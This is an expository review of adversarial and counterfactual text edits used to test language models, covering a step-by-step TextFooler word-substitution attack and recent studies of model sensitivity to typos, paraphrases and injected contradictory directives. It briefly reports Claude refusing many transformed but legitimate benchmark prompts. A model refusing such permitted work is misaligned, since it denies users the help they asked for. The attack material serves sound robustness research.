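# Adversarial and Counterfactual Text Examples in Testing the Robustness of Language Models

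## Text models, human labels and small edits

Researchers test language models with adversarial and counterfactual examples, which are existing texts with a small edit, often to a single word. An adversarial edit changes the model's answer even though the correct answer stays the same, while a counterfactual edit changes the correct answer, so a sound model should change its answer too. These tests help researchers find out whether a model's high benchmark score depends on the features of a text that determine the correct answer.

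A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. It can be written as a function f, where f(x) is the label it predicts for the text x. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) compares this with a labelling oracle O, an idealised judge that returns the true label O(x). In practice human readers stand in for the oracle, and the label they give is called the gold label. The classifier is right about x when f(x) = O(x). A perturbation is a small edit that turns x into a new text x′. A tester then needs both f(x′), which takes one run of the model, and O(x′), which strictly speaking means asking people again.

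Two kinds of model can serve as f. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, the standard models of the late 2010s, need fine-tuning, which is further training on many labelled examples of one task. Large language models can work without fine-tuning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested such models in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ending each prompt with an instruction to answer in one word from a short list. For the models they ran themselves, they took the most probable answer word as the prediction.

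### Four tasks

Most of the research uses four tasks. One is sentiment analysis, in which a model classifies the opinion in a text as positive or negative, or sometimes neutral. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes the test sentences "That cabin crew is extraordinary", which is positive, and "I despised that aircraft", which is negative.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave crowd workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". It entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is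 neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

Paraphrase identification also uses pairs of texts, and the task is to decide whether the two mean the same thing. In an example from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC" but not "Flights from Florida to New York", even though the words are almost the same.

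In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage and a question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answer to each is a stretch of the passage. One passage describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The task has no fixed list of labels, so here f(x) can stand for the stretch of text that the model picks and O(x) for the one that people pick.

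### Where the gold label comes from

In practice, O(x) is decided by a vote among human labelers. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues had four further workers label about 57,000 of the 570,000 sentence pairs, so each of these pairs had five labels, including its original author's. The gold label is whichever label at least three of the five chose. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority and so no gold label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced the smaller but more varied MultiNLI corpus (MNLI), describes the same procedure. Zhang and colleagues were stricter with their paraphrase pairs and kept only those on which at least four of five raters agreed.

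Only some of the disagreement comes from carelessness. One SNLI premise describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and its hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding an umbrella. Three annotators labeled the pair neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. In other cases the label depends on a convention. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences must describe the same event, and neutral if they need not.

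Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that variation in human labels is often legitimate, because two readings can both be right, and that a single gold label discards this information. Plank cites earlier work on inference data that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly distinguishes, in statistical terms, between differences in what annotators believe the right label is and inconsistency in how they report those beliefs.

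This matters more for tests with edited text than for ordinary benchmarks. Saying that "the edit left the gold label unchanged" means comparing two votes. If an edit turns a unanimous vote into three against two, the majority label stays the same even though some readers have changed their minds. When nearly everyone agrees both before and after the edit, treating O as a function with one value per text does little harm.

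### Why a high test score can mislead

The standard way to evaluate a classifier is to split a labelled dataset at random, train on one part, and measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on the other. Because the split is random, an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany a label in the training set also accompanies it in the test set, and a classifier that relies on that feature scores well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of decision rule a shortcut, meaning one that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

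In their demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned the positions. A rule based on shape would have scored just as well on the original test, as would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which of the three rules the network was using.

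Text datasets also contain cues that let a model predict labels without doing the intended task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on hypotheses without their premises. Although the task makes no sense without the premise, the classifier correctly labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with 34% to 35% for always guessing the most common label. It could do this because of how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a premise, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since "animal" and "outdoors", both from the instructions' example about dogs in a field, were among the strongest signs of entailment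 in SNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues then sorted the test items by whether the premise-blind classifier had got them right. On SNLI, the best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. The gap suggests that the full model also relied on telltale words, but doesn't prove it, because items with those words may also be easier inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal".

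A more direct method is to write items on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. The MultiNLI training set encourages this assumption, since 2,158 of its pairs fit the rule and 261 break it. So they built pairs such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Four models with high MultiNLI scores, including BERT, got fewer than 10% right in most of these cases, where chance is 50%. Zhang and colleagues found much the same with paraphrases. After training on question pairs from Quora, BERT scored over 90% on the ordinary Quora test but 33% on pairs with reordered words. Adding some 12,000 such pairs to the training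 data raised the 33% to 85%, so the model could learn to use word order when the data required it.

Current models are far stronger than those older ones, but the benchmarks still have the same problem. Having language models write the data doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that never see the premise also do well on inference pairs that language models wrote.

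Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the test items and gave what was left to eight large language models and to fine-tuned encoders. People find many of the resulting items difficult or impossible to label, so accuracy ought to collapse. To compare systems, they computed the share of above-chance performance that each one kept,

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_clean and s_pert are the scores before and after the deletion and c is the score from guessing. A three-label classifier that falls from 90% to 60%, for instance, keeps about 47%. On MultiNLI every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72%. On ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses specifically to fool strong models, the same systems kept 14% to 29%. A single model that reasons before answering showed no such contrast, though the researchers ran it on only 400 items per task.

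One explanation would be that the models had memorised MultiNLI, an old and widely copied dataset. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text too recent to be in any of the models' training data. Some items imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. All eight language models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items, which suggests that they used shortcuts. Yet with the nouns in place, the same models scored 93% to 98% on the items without cues. They can evidently draw the inference without a shortcut, and one cannot tell from a high MultiNLI score whether a model did so.

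### Editing the input and watching the output

Robustness tests check which features a model relies on by editing the input and observing the output. Ribeiro and colleagues built a general testing method around two such checks. Their invariance tests apply edits that should not affect the prediction, so a change shows that the model depends on a feature that should not matter. Their directional tests apply edits that should move the prediction in a known way, and if it stays the same, the model is ignoring a feature that should matter. In airline tweets, swapping one place name for another changed the prediction of Google's 2019 commercial sentiment model in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative remark such as "You are lame" made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

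Tests like these need no labelled data, because they compare the model's predictions with one another. But the tester must judge correctly how the edit affects the gold label. With images, the effect is seldom in doubt, because noise too faint to see cannot change what a picture shows. With text, Jia and Liang (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that changing even one word can drastically alter a paragraph's meaning.

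Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, divide edits into label-preserving ones, which leave the gold label unchanged, and label-changing ones. They treat whether an edit preserves meaning as a separate question, because an edit can change the meaning of a text without changing its label. Chen and colleagues give an example from natural language inference. The premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" entails "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" alters the premise's meaning, but the entailment still holds because it rests on the second half of the sentence.

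A sentiment classifier correctly labels "The film is riveting" as positive. Replacing "film" with "movie" preserves the correct label, and replacing "riveting" with "tedious" changes it to negative. After either edit, the classifier's prediction may stay the same or change, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Edited text | Prediction stays positive | Prediction changes to negative |
|---|---|---|
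| "The movie is riveting" (gold label stays positive) | Correct | Wrong: over-sensitivity |
| "The film is tedious" (gold label changes to negative) | Wrong: over-stability | Correct |

An over-sensitive model changes its answer when it should not, and an over-stable model keeps its answer when it should change it. Chen and colleagues call these failures fickleness and obstinacy. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) call the edits that test for them "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". For example, a dialogue system that answers "I want some coffee" by promising coffee should respond differently to "I don't want some coffee".

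Neither row is enough by itself to test robustness. For example, a program that answers "positive" to every text is never over-sensitive, but it fails whenever the gold label changes to negative.

The table applies only when the original prediction was correct and there are two labels. If the classifier had called "The film is riveting" negative, a switch to positive on "The movie is riveting" would be a lucky correction, even though the gold label stayed the same. In natural language inference, an edit may turn an entailment into a contradiction while the model's prediction moves from entailment to neutral. Both the gold label and the prediction have changed, but the model is still wrong. After a label-changing edit, the prediction must therefore match the new gold label.

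Both terms were in use elsewhere before researchers applied them to text. "Adversarial example" comes from image classification, where Szegedy and colleagues and then Goodfellow and colleagues showed in the mid-2010s that barely visible changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. "Counterfactual" comes from the philosophy of conditionals such as "if S were the case, Q would be the case", especially David Lewis's 1973 work. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2021) credits Wachter and colleagues (2017) with first using Lewis's account to explain the decisions of machine-learning systems.

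## Adversarial examples in text: how they are made and what they measure

An adversarial example is a single, concrete case of over-sensitivity. Take a text x that the classifier f labels correctly, so that f(x) = O(x). An edited version x′ is an adversarial example, in the narrow sense, if the test allows the edit and

f(x′) ≠ f(x), while O(x′) = O(x).

A program that tries hundreds of edits per text cannot ask human readers for the gold label of each one, so attacks depend heavily on which edits are allowed. The tester decides in advance which edits are mild enough to leave the gold label unchanged, and the program searches only among those. If the gold label is unchanged and an edit changes a correct prediction, the new prediction must be wrong.

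Changes to an image can be kept invisible by limiting how much each pixel may change. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source library of attacks, shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels as an airliner after invisible noise is added. Text has no equivalent, because any change to a sentence is visible. Even a limit of one letter would be too loose, since it allows "The ending is now clear" to become "The ending is not clear".

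In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed four kinds of constraint to replace invisibility and illustrated them with edits to Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Semantics: the edit must keep the meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- Grammaticality: the edit must not add grammatical errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
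- Overlap: only so many characters may differ, which excludes heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's".
- Non-suspicion: the text must look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader may well suspect that someone has altered it.

In this scheme, an attack succeeds if it reaches its goal, usually a wrong label, and x′ passes every constraint the tester has chosen. Which constraints make sense depends on the attacker's purpose. A student who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs grammatical text. People who share pirated PDFs may not care about visible changes to the file, as long as the content is intact.

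Only one of the four constraints, semantics, bears directly on whether O(x′) = O(x), and it is a proxy for the gold label. An edit that preserves a text's meaning nearly always preserves its label. Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### A word-substitution attack, step by step

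*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that researchers still use for comparison. It needs only the model's predicted label and its confidence in each label, not access to the model's internals. Suppose a sentiment classifier has correctly labelled a review as positive. The attack then works as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the confidence in "positive" falls. If a deletion already changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Sort the words by this importance score and leave out function words such as "the" and "when".
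2. For the most important word, look up its 50 nearest neighbours among word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. Keep only neighbours above a minimum similarity that are the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the review and compare the new text with the old one, using a separate model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. Drop the candidates that score too low.
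4. Run the classifier on the remaining versions. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

If the words run out before the label changes, the attack has failed on that review.

Sometimes a very small edit is enough to change a model's prediction. One Rotten Tomatoes review advises, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Morris and colleagues used a stricter version of TextFooler to change BERT's prediction for this review by replacing "film" with "films".

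None of these steps involves the human judge O. Jin and colleagues define a valid adversarial example as one that changes the prediction and has a similarity to the original of at least some threshold ε. The similarity score thus replaces human judgment, although human raters later judged that many TextFooler edits did change the meaning.

The search also tries only a small fraction of the possible changes. If ten words in a review have 50 possible replacements each, there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to combine them. Against BERT, TextFooler queried the model an average of 166 times for one-sentence film reviews and 1,134 times for the longer reviews in the IMDB dataset. This limited search still cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on the short reviews by changing about one word in six, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB by changing about one word in sixteen.

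### Attack success rate and after-attack accuracy

Researchers summarise attack results with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of texts the model originally labelled correctly for which the attack finds an edit that meets its goal. After-attack accuracy is the share of all texts that the model labels correctly and on which the attack fails.

TextAttack gives a worked example with 200 film reviews and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The model labelled 157 reviews correctly, an accuracy of 78.5%. An attack that misspells words succeeded on 128 of these, so the attack success rate was 128/157, or 81.5%. The other 29 reviews survived, which makes the after-attack accuracy 29/200, or 14.5%. In general,

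after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank models differently. If a model has 90% accuracy and attacks succeed on 60% of the texts it classified correctly, its accuracy falls to 36%. If another model has 60% accuracy and attacks succeed on 50% of those texts, its accuracy falls to 30%. The second model is harder to attack but gives fewer correct answers under attack.

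Both numbers also depend on how strict the constraints are. Loosening the similarity threshold allows more edits, so the success rate rises even though the model is the same. TextFooler's originally reported success rates were higher than those of an earlier attack that searches with a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks identical constraints, the older search method did better, and they attribute TextFooler's reported advantage to its more lenient constraints.

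### Characters, words and paraphrases

Word substitution is one of several kinds of edit. Character edits misspell words, on the assumption that a reader will mentally correct them. Some imitate ordinary typing errors, while others change the few characters that hurt the model's performance most. Word edits insert words, remove them, or replace them with near-synonyms. Paraphrases rewrite the whole sentence. Researchers used to produce them with translation systems and now often use large language models.

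Each kind can alter the gold label in its own way. A misspelling may produce another valid word or number, a near-synonym may be stronger or weaker than the original, and a program that writes paraphrases may change the meaning by mistake. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models set priorities, had a model reword 285 questions and discarded 23 of the results because they failed checks by two judges.

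### Searching for the worst case, or measuring the average

TextFooler searches for edits that make the model under attack fail, while other tests apply the same edits to every item regardless of how the model responds. A search is a worst-case test, because it counts an item as a failure if even one allowed edit makes the model get it wrong. Fixed edits give an average-case test of how often the model fails on edits of a given kind.

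Testing with random edits and testing with a complete search can give very different scores. If every text in a dataset has 100 allowed edits and a model fails on exactly one of them for each text, the model scores about 99% when tested on one random edit per text. A complete search would find the bad edit for every text, giving a score of zero.

Some tests fall in between. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a competition on maths problems that groups edits into seven families, such as rewording, renaming and typos. For each problem p and model m, it takes the largest drop in accuracy over the families φ,

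Δ(m, p) = max over φ of (a₀ − a_φ),

where a₀ is the accuracy on the original problem and a_φ the accuracy on the edited versions. The competition considers only problems that the model always solves in their original form. A problem counts as robust for a model if Δ is at most 0.10. The edits do not depend on the model's responses, but the score depends on the worst family. One of the seven families adds a premise that makes the problem unsolvable, so a model can also lose its "robust" label by failing to change its answer.

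People can also search for adversarial examples. For the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts edited competition problems by exploiting mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions while keeping the answer the same. On one problem, the edits cut the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B from 70% to 20%.

An adversarial example found by a worst-case test, like a failed invariance test, shows that the model's output depends on something irrelevant. This matters when someone has a motive to look for such texts, for example to get spam past a filter. The example doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into the problem, because the search selected the text for its effect on the model. An average-case test can estimate that frequency if its edits resemble what users really type.

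A single changed answer in an average-case test is weaker evidence that the edit had an effect if the model's answers also vary without edits. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently each time. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran each item once per edit, so they cannot separate this randomness from the effect of the edit. They therefore treat their measure of variation as an upper bound on what the edits caused.

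Passing either kind of test proves much less than failing it. A model can score well on average and still break on rare edits, as in the example with 100 edits. The study of priorities found no reliable effect of rewording on the four models it tested, but it rightly notes that this result "does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect".

A model may appear robust only because the search for adversarial examples was too short. *SEP-Attack* (2026) limited TextFooler to 100 queries per text, and TextFooler then succeeded on only 7.1% of IMDB reviews against BERT. In the original TextFooler experiments, with about 1,100 queries per review, the success rate works out to 85%. The study's own method, which prepares its edits on other classifiers and then needs only ten queries to the target, succeeded on 99.1%.

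Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, came to the same conclusion about models that score texts, for instance to rank search results. Their attacks edit an irrelevant passage, or an answer that people had rejected, until the model prefers it to the right one. The gold label probably still holds after these edits, since scrambling an irrelevant passage is unlikely to make it relevant. With up to 512 rounds of edits and 256 candidates per round, the attacks succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases against models without special training. Smaller search budgets made the same models look more robust than they were. Training on several kinds of attack helped against some attacks more than others. For models that rate chatbot answers, it lowered the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93% to 63%, but swaps proposed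 by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time.

After-attack accuracy can therefore be too high if the search missed edits that would have worked, or too low if some successful edits changed the correct answer. A proof that covers every allowed edit would avoid the first error. Morris and colleagues mention interval bound propagation, a technique that can guarantee a model's robustness to all edits within a certain distance.

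### Evidence from large language models in 2026

Worst-case results for large language models are scarcer, and many concern older models. *SEP-Attack* reports success rates against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 of 64% to 73% on Yelp reviews and 32% to 42% on news topics. Most recent studies use fixed edits, which take less computation and give every model the same test.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, started from 677 problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They changed only people's names in half of the problems and only the format of numbers in the other half, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the edited one. Mistral-7B flipped on 45.1% of the problems, Llama-3-8B on 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B on 28.8%. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters,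 the values it learns in training.) Number-format changes caused about twice as many flips as name changes.

These rates are surprisingly high. Mistral-7B flipped on 63.1% of the problems with reformatted numbers, so by the definition of a flip it must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals. But *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of only 39.7% on GSM8K for a later version of the same model. The two teams used different samples and prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Until the gap is resolved, the finding that number formats matter more than names is safer to rely on than the exact rates.

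Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of noise on GSM8K and on three tests of reading and common sense. Two kinds altered one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. The third only inserted fillers such as "um". On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean text, 70.6% with keyboard errors, 56.9% with swapped letters and 84.0% with fillers. They attribute the difference to tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text. A misspelling breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments, whereas "um" only adds familiar ones.

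Their tests of GPT-5.4 had similar results. Without reasoning, its average accuracy over the four tasks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard errors and to 85.8% with swapped letters. With reasoning set to high, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% with keyboard errors and to 81.8% with swapped letters. However, each task had only 100 questions, so chance alone can shift a score by several points. In one condition, the model scored three points higher with swapped letters.

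Typos in maths problems can change the correct answer. If an edit turns 48 into 84, a model that correctly solves the new problem gets no credit. Zhu and colleagues looked at problems that four smaller models had solved in their clean form. After character swaps, the models failed on 77% of the problems in which a swap involved a number, and on 33% of the others. Some of the failures on problems with altered numbers are probably not adversarial examples, because the correct answer changed with the number. The 33% failure rate on the other problems shows that the effect does not depend on numbers alone.

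Romanou and colleagues checked their edits more carefully: a language model judged samples of every kind of edit, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted function words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited question still contained all the crucial information. The researchers then tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the drop in accuracy under the most harmful edit in each group. The table gives these drops in percentage points for four of the models, averaged over the benchmarks.

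| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study reports a loss of up to about 21%. An earlier version gave the figure as 12%, which *perturber* (2026), a description of a tool for generating such edits, still quotes. For most models the losses are much smaller, but large enough to affect comparisons. Among the six open-weight models, a single kind of edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

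Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 when the model answers an item correctly under some edit and 0 when it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt,

where V_item comes from some items being harder than others, and V_prompt from the same item being right under one edit and wrong under another. An item that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to V_prompt. For most of the open-weight models, V_prompt made up roughly half of the total, and for the commercial models more than a quarter. This doesn't mean that edits cost a model half of its accuracy. A very accurate model has little variation to divide up, so even a few unstable items can form a large share of it.

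The most reassuring results come from Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. Golsefid turned 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 test items, with seven types of edit at five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the candidates, including any that altered the numbers needed for the answer. Golsefid's stability score is an accuracy in which heavily edited items count for more:

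stability = Σ (correctᵢ × changeᵢ) / Σ changeᵢ,

where changeᵢ is the share of the text that differs from the original. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved 98.0% of the original problems, and its stability was 96.5% under paraphrase, 98.9% under typing noise and 98.5% under changes of format. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash held up almost as well. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini scored 72.3% on the originals and 47.2% under typing noise.

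One type of edit left the problem intact but added contradictory directives, ranging from mild suggestions to commands presented as system instructions. Each of the four models fell below 80% of its baseline accuracy at some level of severity. Whether such an edit preserves the correct answer is debatable, because it also changes the model's instructions.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains part of the difference. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied heavy typing noise to small models on classification tasks. The noise changed 16.0% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% for one with 9 billion. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, while the leading commercial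 models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the transformed prompts. All three models in *Fragile Reasoning* have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their flip rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems. But larger models can still be vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.5 lost nearly as much to word-level edits in Brittlebench as open models with 70 billion parameters did.

The measures also differ. A drop in accuracy is a net figure, in which newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones, whereas a flip rate counts only the newly wrong answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording the factual questions in the SimpleQA test lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by just 0.9 points, but the mismatch rate between original and reworded questions was 13.9%. This helps explain how Llama-3-8B can have a flip rate of 33.5% while its successor shows a drop of 0.0 under paraphrase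 in Brittlebench. The tasks differ too, and a multiple-choice question leaves less room for error than a multi-step calculation. Romanou and colleagues add that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by using more standard language.

The type of edit may also affect the results. Golsefid's typing noise had to leave all numbers intact, while Zhu and colleagues allowed errors anywhere, which may be one reason why o4-mini's performance barely fell and GPT-5.4's did. The effect of a paraphrase can also vary by model. In *FormInv* (2026), a study of mathematical statements, Claude Sonnet failed on 16.7% of paraphrases that reversed the order of a comparison, and GPT-4o failed on none. When the paraphrase spelled out a definition instead, GPT-4o failed more often than Claude. By contrast, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that different edits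 act as largely interchangeable noise and that models are more robust on tasks they do well. Both findings could hold if the first applies to carefully targeted rewording and the second to superficial changes such as replacing spaces with tabs.

The effect of reasoning is the least settled. Brittlebench ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the model may lose less at full effort. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss under the most harmful word-level edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. GPT-5.4's losses were larger when it reasoned more, but o4-mini, which always reasons, was the most stable model in Golsefid's study. Only the Claude and GPT-5.4 results compare the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and the GPT-5.4 comparison has too few questions to show that reasoning does harm.

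## Counterfactual examples in text: three definitions under one name

A "counterfactual example" is a small edit that changes a text's label, but researchers differ on which label must change. Some require a change in the model's prediction, f(x), others require a change in the gold label, O(x), and a few require both. The table applies the three definitions to one-word edits of "The film is riveting", which the classifier correctly labelled positive.

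| Edited text | Classifier's new label | Prediction changes | Gold label changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie is riveting" | Negative | Yes | No | No |
| "The film is tedious" | Positive | No | Yes | No |
| "The film is tedious" | Negative | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Readers therefore can't tell from the word "counterfactual" alone what a researcher has checked. The edit to "movie" in the top row is also an adversarial example in the narrow sense.

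### When the prediction must change

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for a model to decide otherwise. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people. A bank might tell an applicant that its model refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant can use this to contest the decision, or to see what would change it, without knowing how the model works. The explanation is only about the model, so it can cite a factor that is no good reason for the decision, such as the applicant's star sign.

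For text, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, define a counterfactual c of a text x as the solution to

minimise dist(x, c) over c, subject to f(c) = y′,

where y′ is a label other than f(x). In words, c is the closest text to x that the model labels y′. The gold label O appears nowhere in the formula, so changing "film" to "movie" qualifies if it changes the prediction.

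When there are more than two labels, the explanation depends on the target y′. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", with the answer "the drawer". Deleting "not" would explain why the answer is not "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" would explain why it is not "in the laundry hamper".

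The choice of distance measure also affects which features a counterfactual changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for the closest change that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0. When they measured distance by squared differences, the closest change lowered the grade average to 1.5 and the exam score to 38.4. When they added up absolute differences, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34.0.

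### When the gold label must change

Tests and training data need edited texts with known correct answers. A writer can change "riveting" to "tedious", record the new label as negative, and give the sentence to any classifier. Contrast sets consist of edits like this, written without using a model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that contrast sets therefore cannot explain a model. The edit makes the sentence negative in English, but it doesn't show which words a particular classifier relies on.

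Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, make the same distinction between counterfactuals that flip the true label, for use as training data, and explanations that flip a prediction. Confusing the two can reinforce a classifier's mistakes. If a classifier wrongly switches to negative on "The movie is riveting", adding that sentence to the training data with the label "negative" would train the classifier to repeat the error. For this reason, Ross and colleagues warn against carelessly using their explanations as training examples.

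### When both must change

In the survey by Wang, Qiu and colleagues, the ideal counterfactual changes both the human judgement and the model's prediction. A stricter version, f(c) = O(c) = y′, also requires the two to agree. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a similar condition for models of molecules, and calls a counterfactual "truthful" if the model's new prediction is also correct. Checking this requires an oracle, because existing datasets seldom contain the generated molecules.

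Cito, Murali and colleagues faced the same difficulty at Facebook in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021), with models that predict, for example, whether a change to a program will slow it down. Their definition requires an edit to change both the prediction and the true answer while keeping the program natural-looking. They concede that their algorithm can't enforce the change in the true answer, because it has no access to that answer. But they expect few violations, since an accurate model's predictions nearly always match the truth on natural inputs.

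This argument is weaker than it looks because the search selects edits that change the model's prediction. Suppose a positive review has 200 natural edits, and ten of them make it negative. The model labels those ten correctly but mislabels ten of the other 190 as negative. It is 95% accurate on the 200 edits, yet half of the twenty edits that change its prediction leave the gold label unchanged.

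Cito and colleagues also found such failures useful, because a counterfactual that makes no sense to an engineer suggests that the model's original prediction was wrong. With the explanations, three engineers and researchers correctly judged whether an alarm was real in 26 of 30 cases, though the study did not measure how well they would have done without the explanations.

Requiring the gold label to change would also rule out explanations of a model's mistakes, which are some of the most useful. In one reading-comprehension story, Mark goes up once in George's small plane and afterwards jokingly thanks George for "those two trips", his first and his last. The model answered that Mark had gone up twice. When Ross and colleagues' method removed the mention of two trips, the model switched to "only once". That was also the correct answer for the original story, so the gold label didn't change,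 but the edit suggested that the joke had misled the model.

Madsen and colleagues require a counterfactual to have a different gold label, even when it serves as an explanation. They acknowledge a tension here, because the gold label doesn't depend on the model, whereas the search for an explanation should follow the model's behaviour.

### Validity, proximity, fluency and diversity

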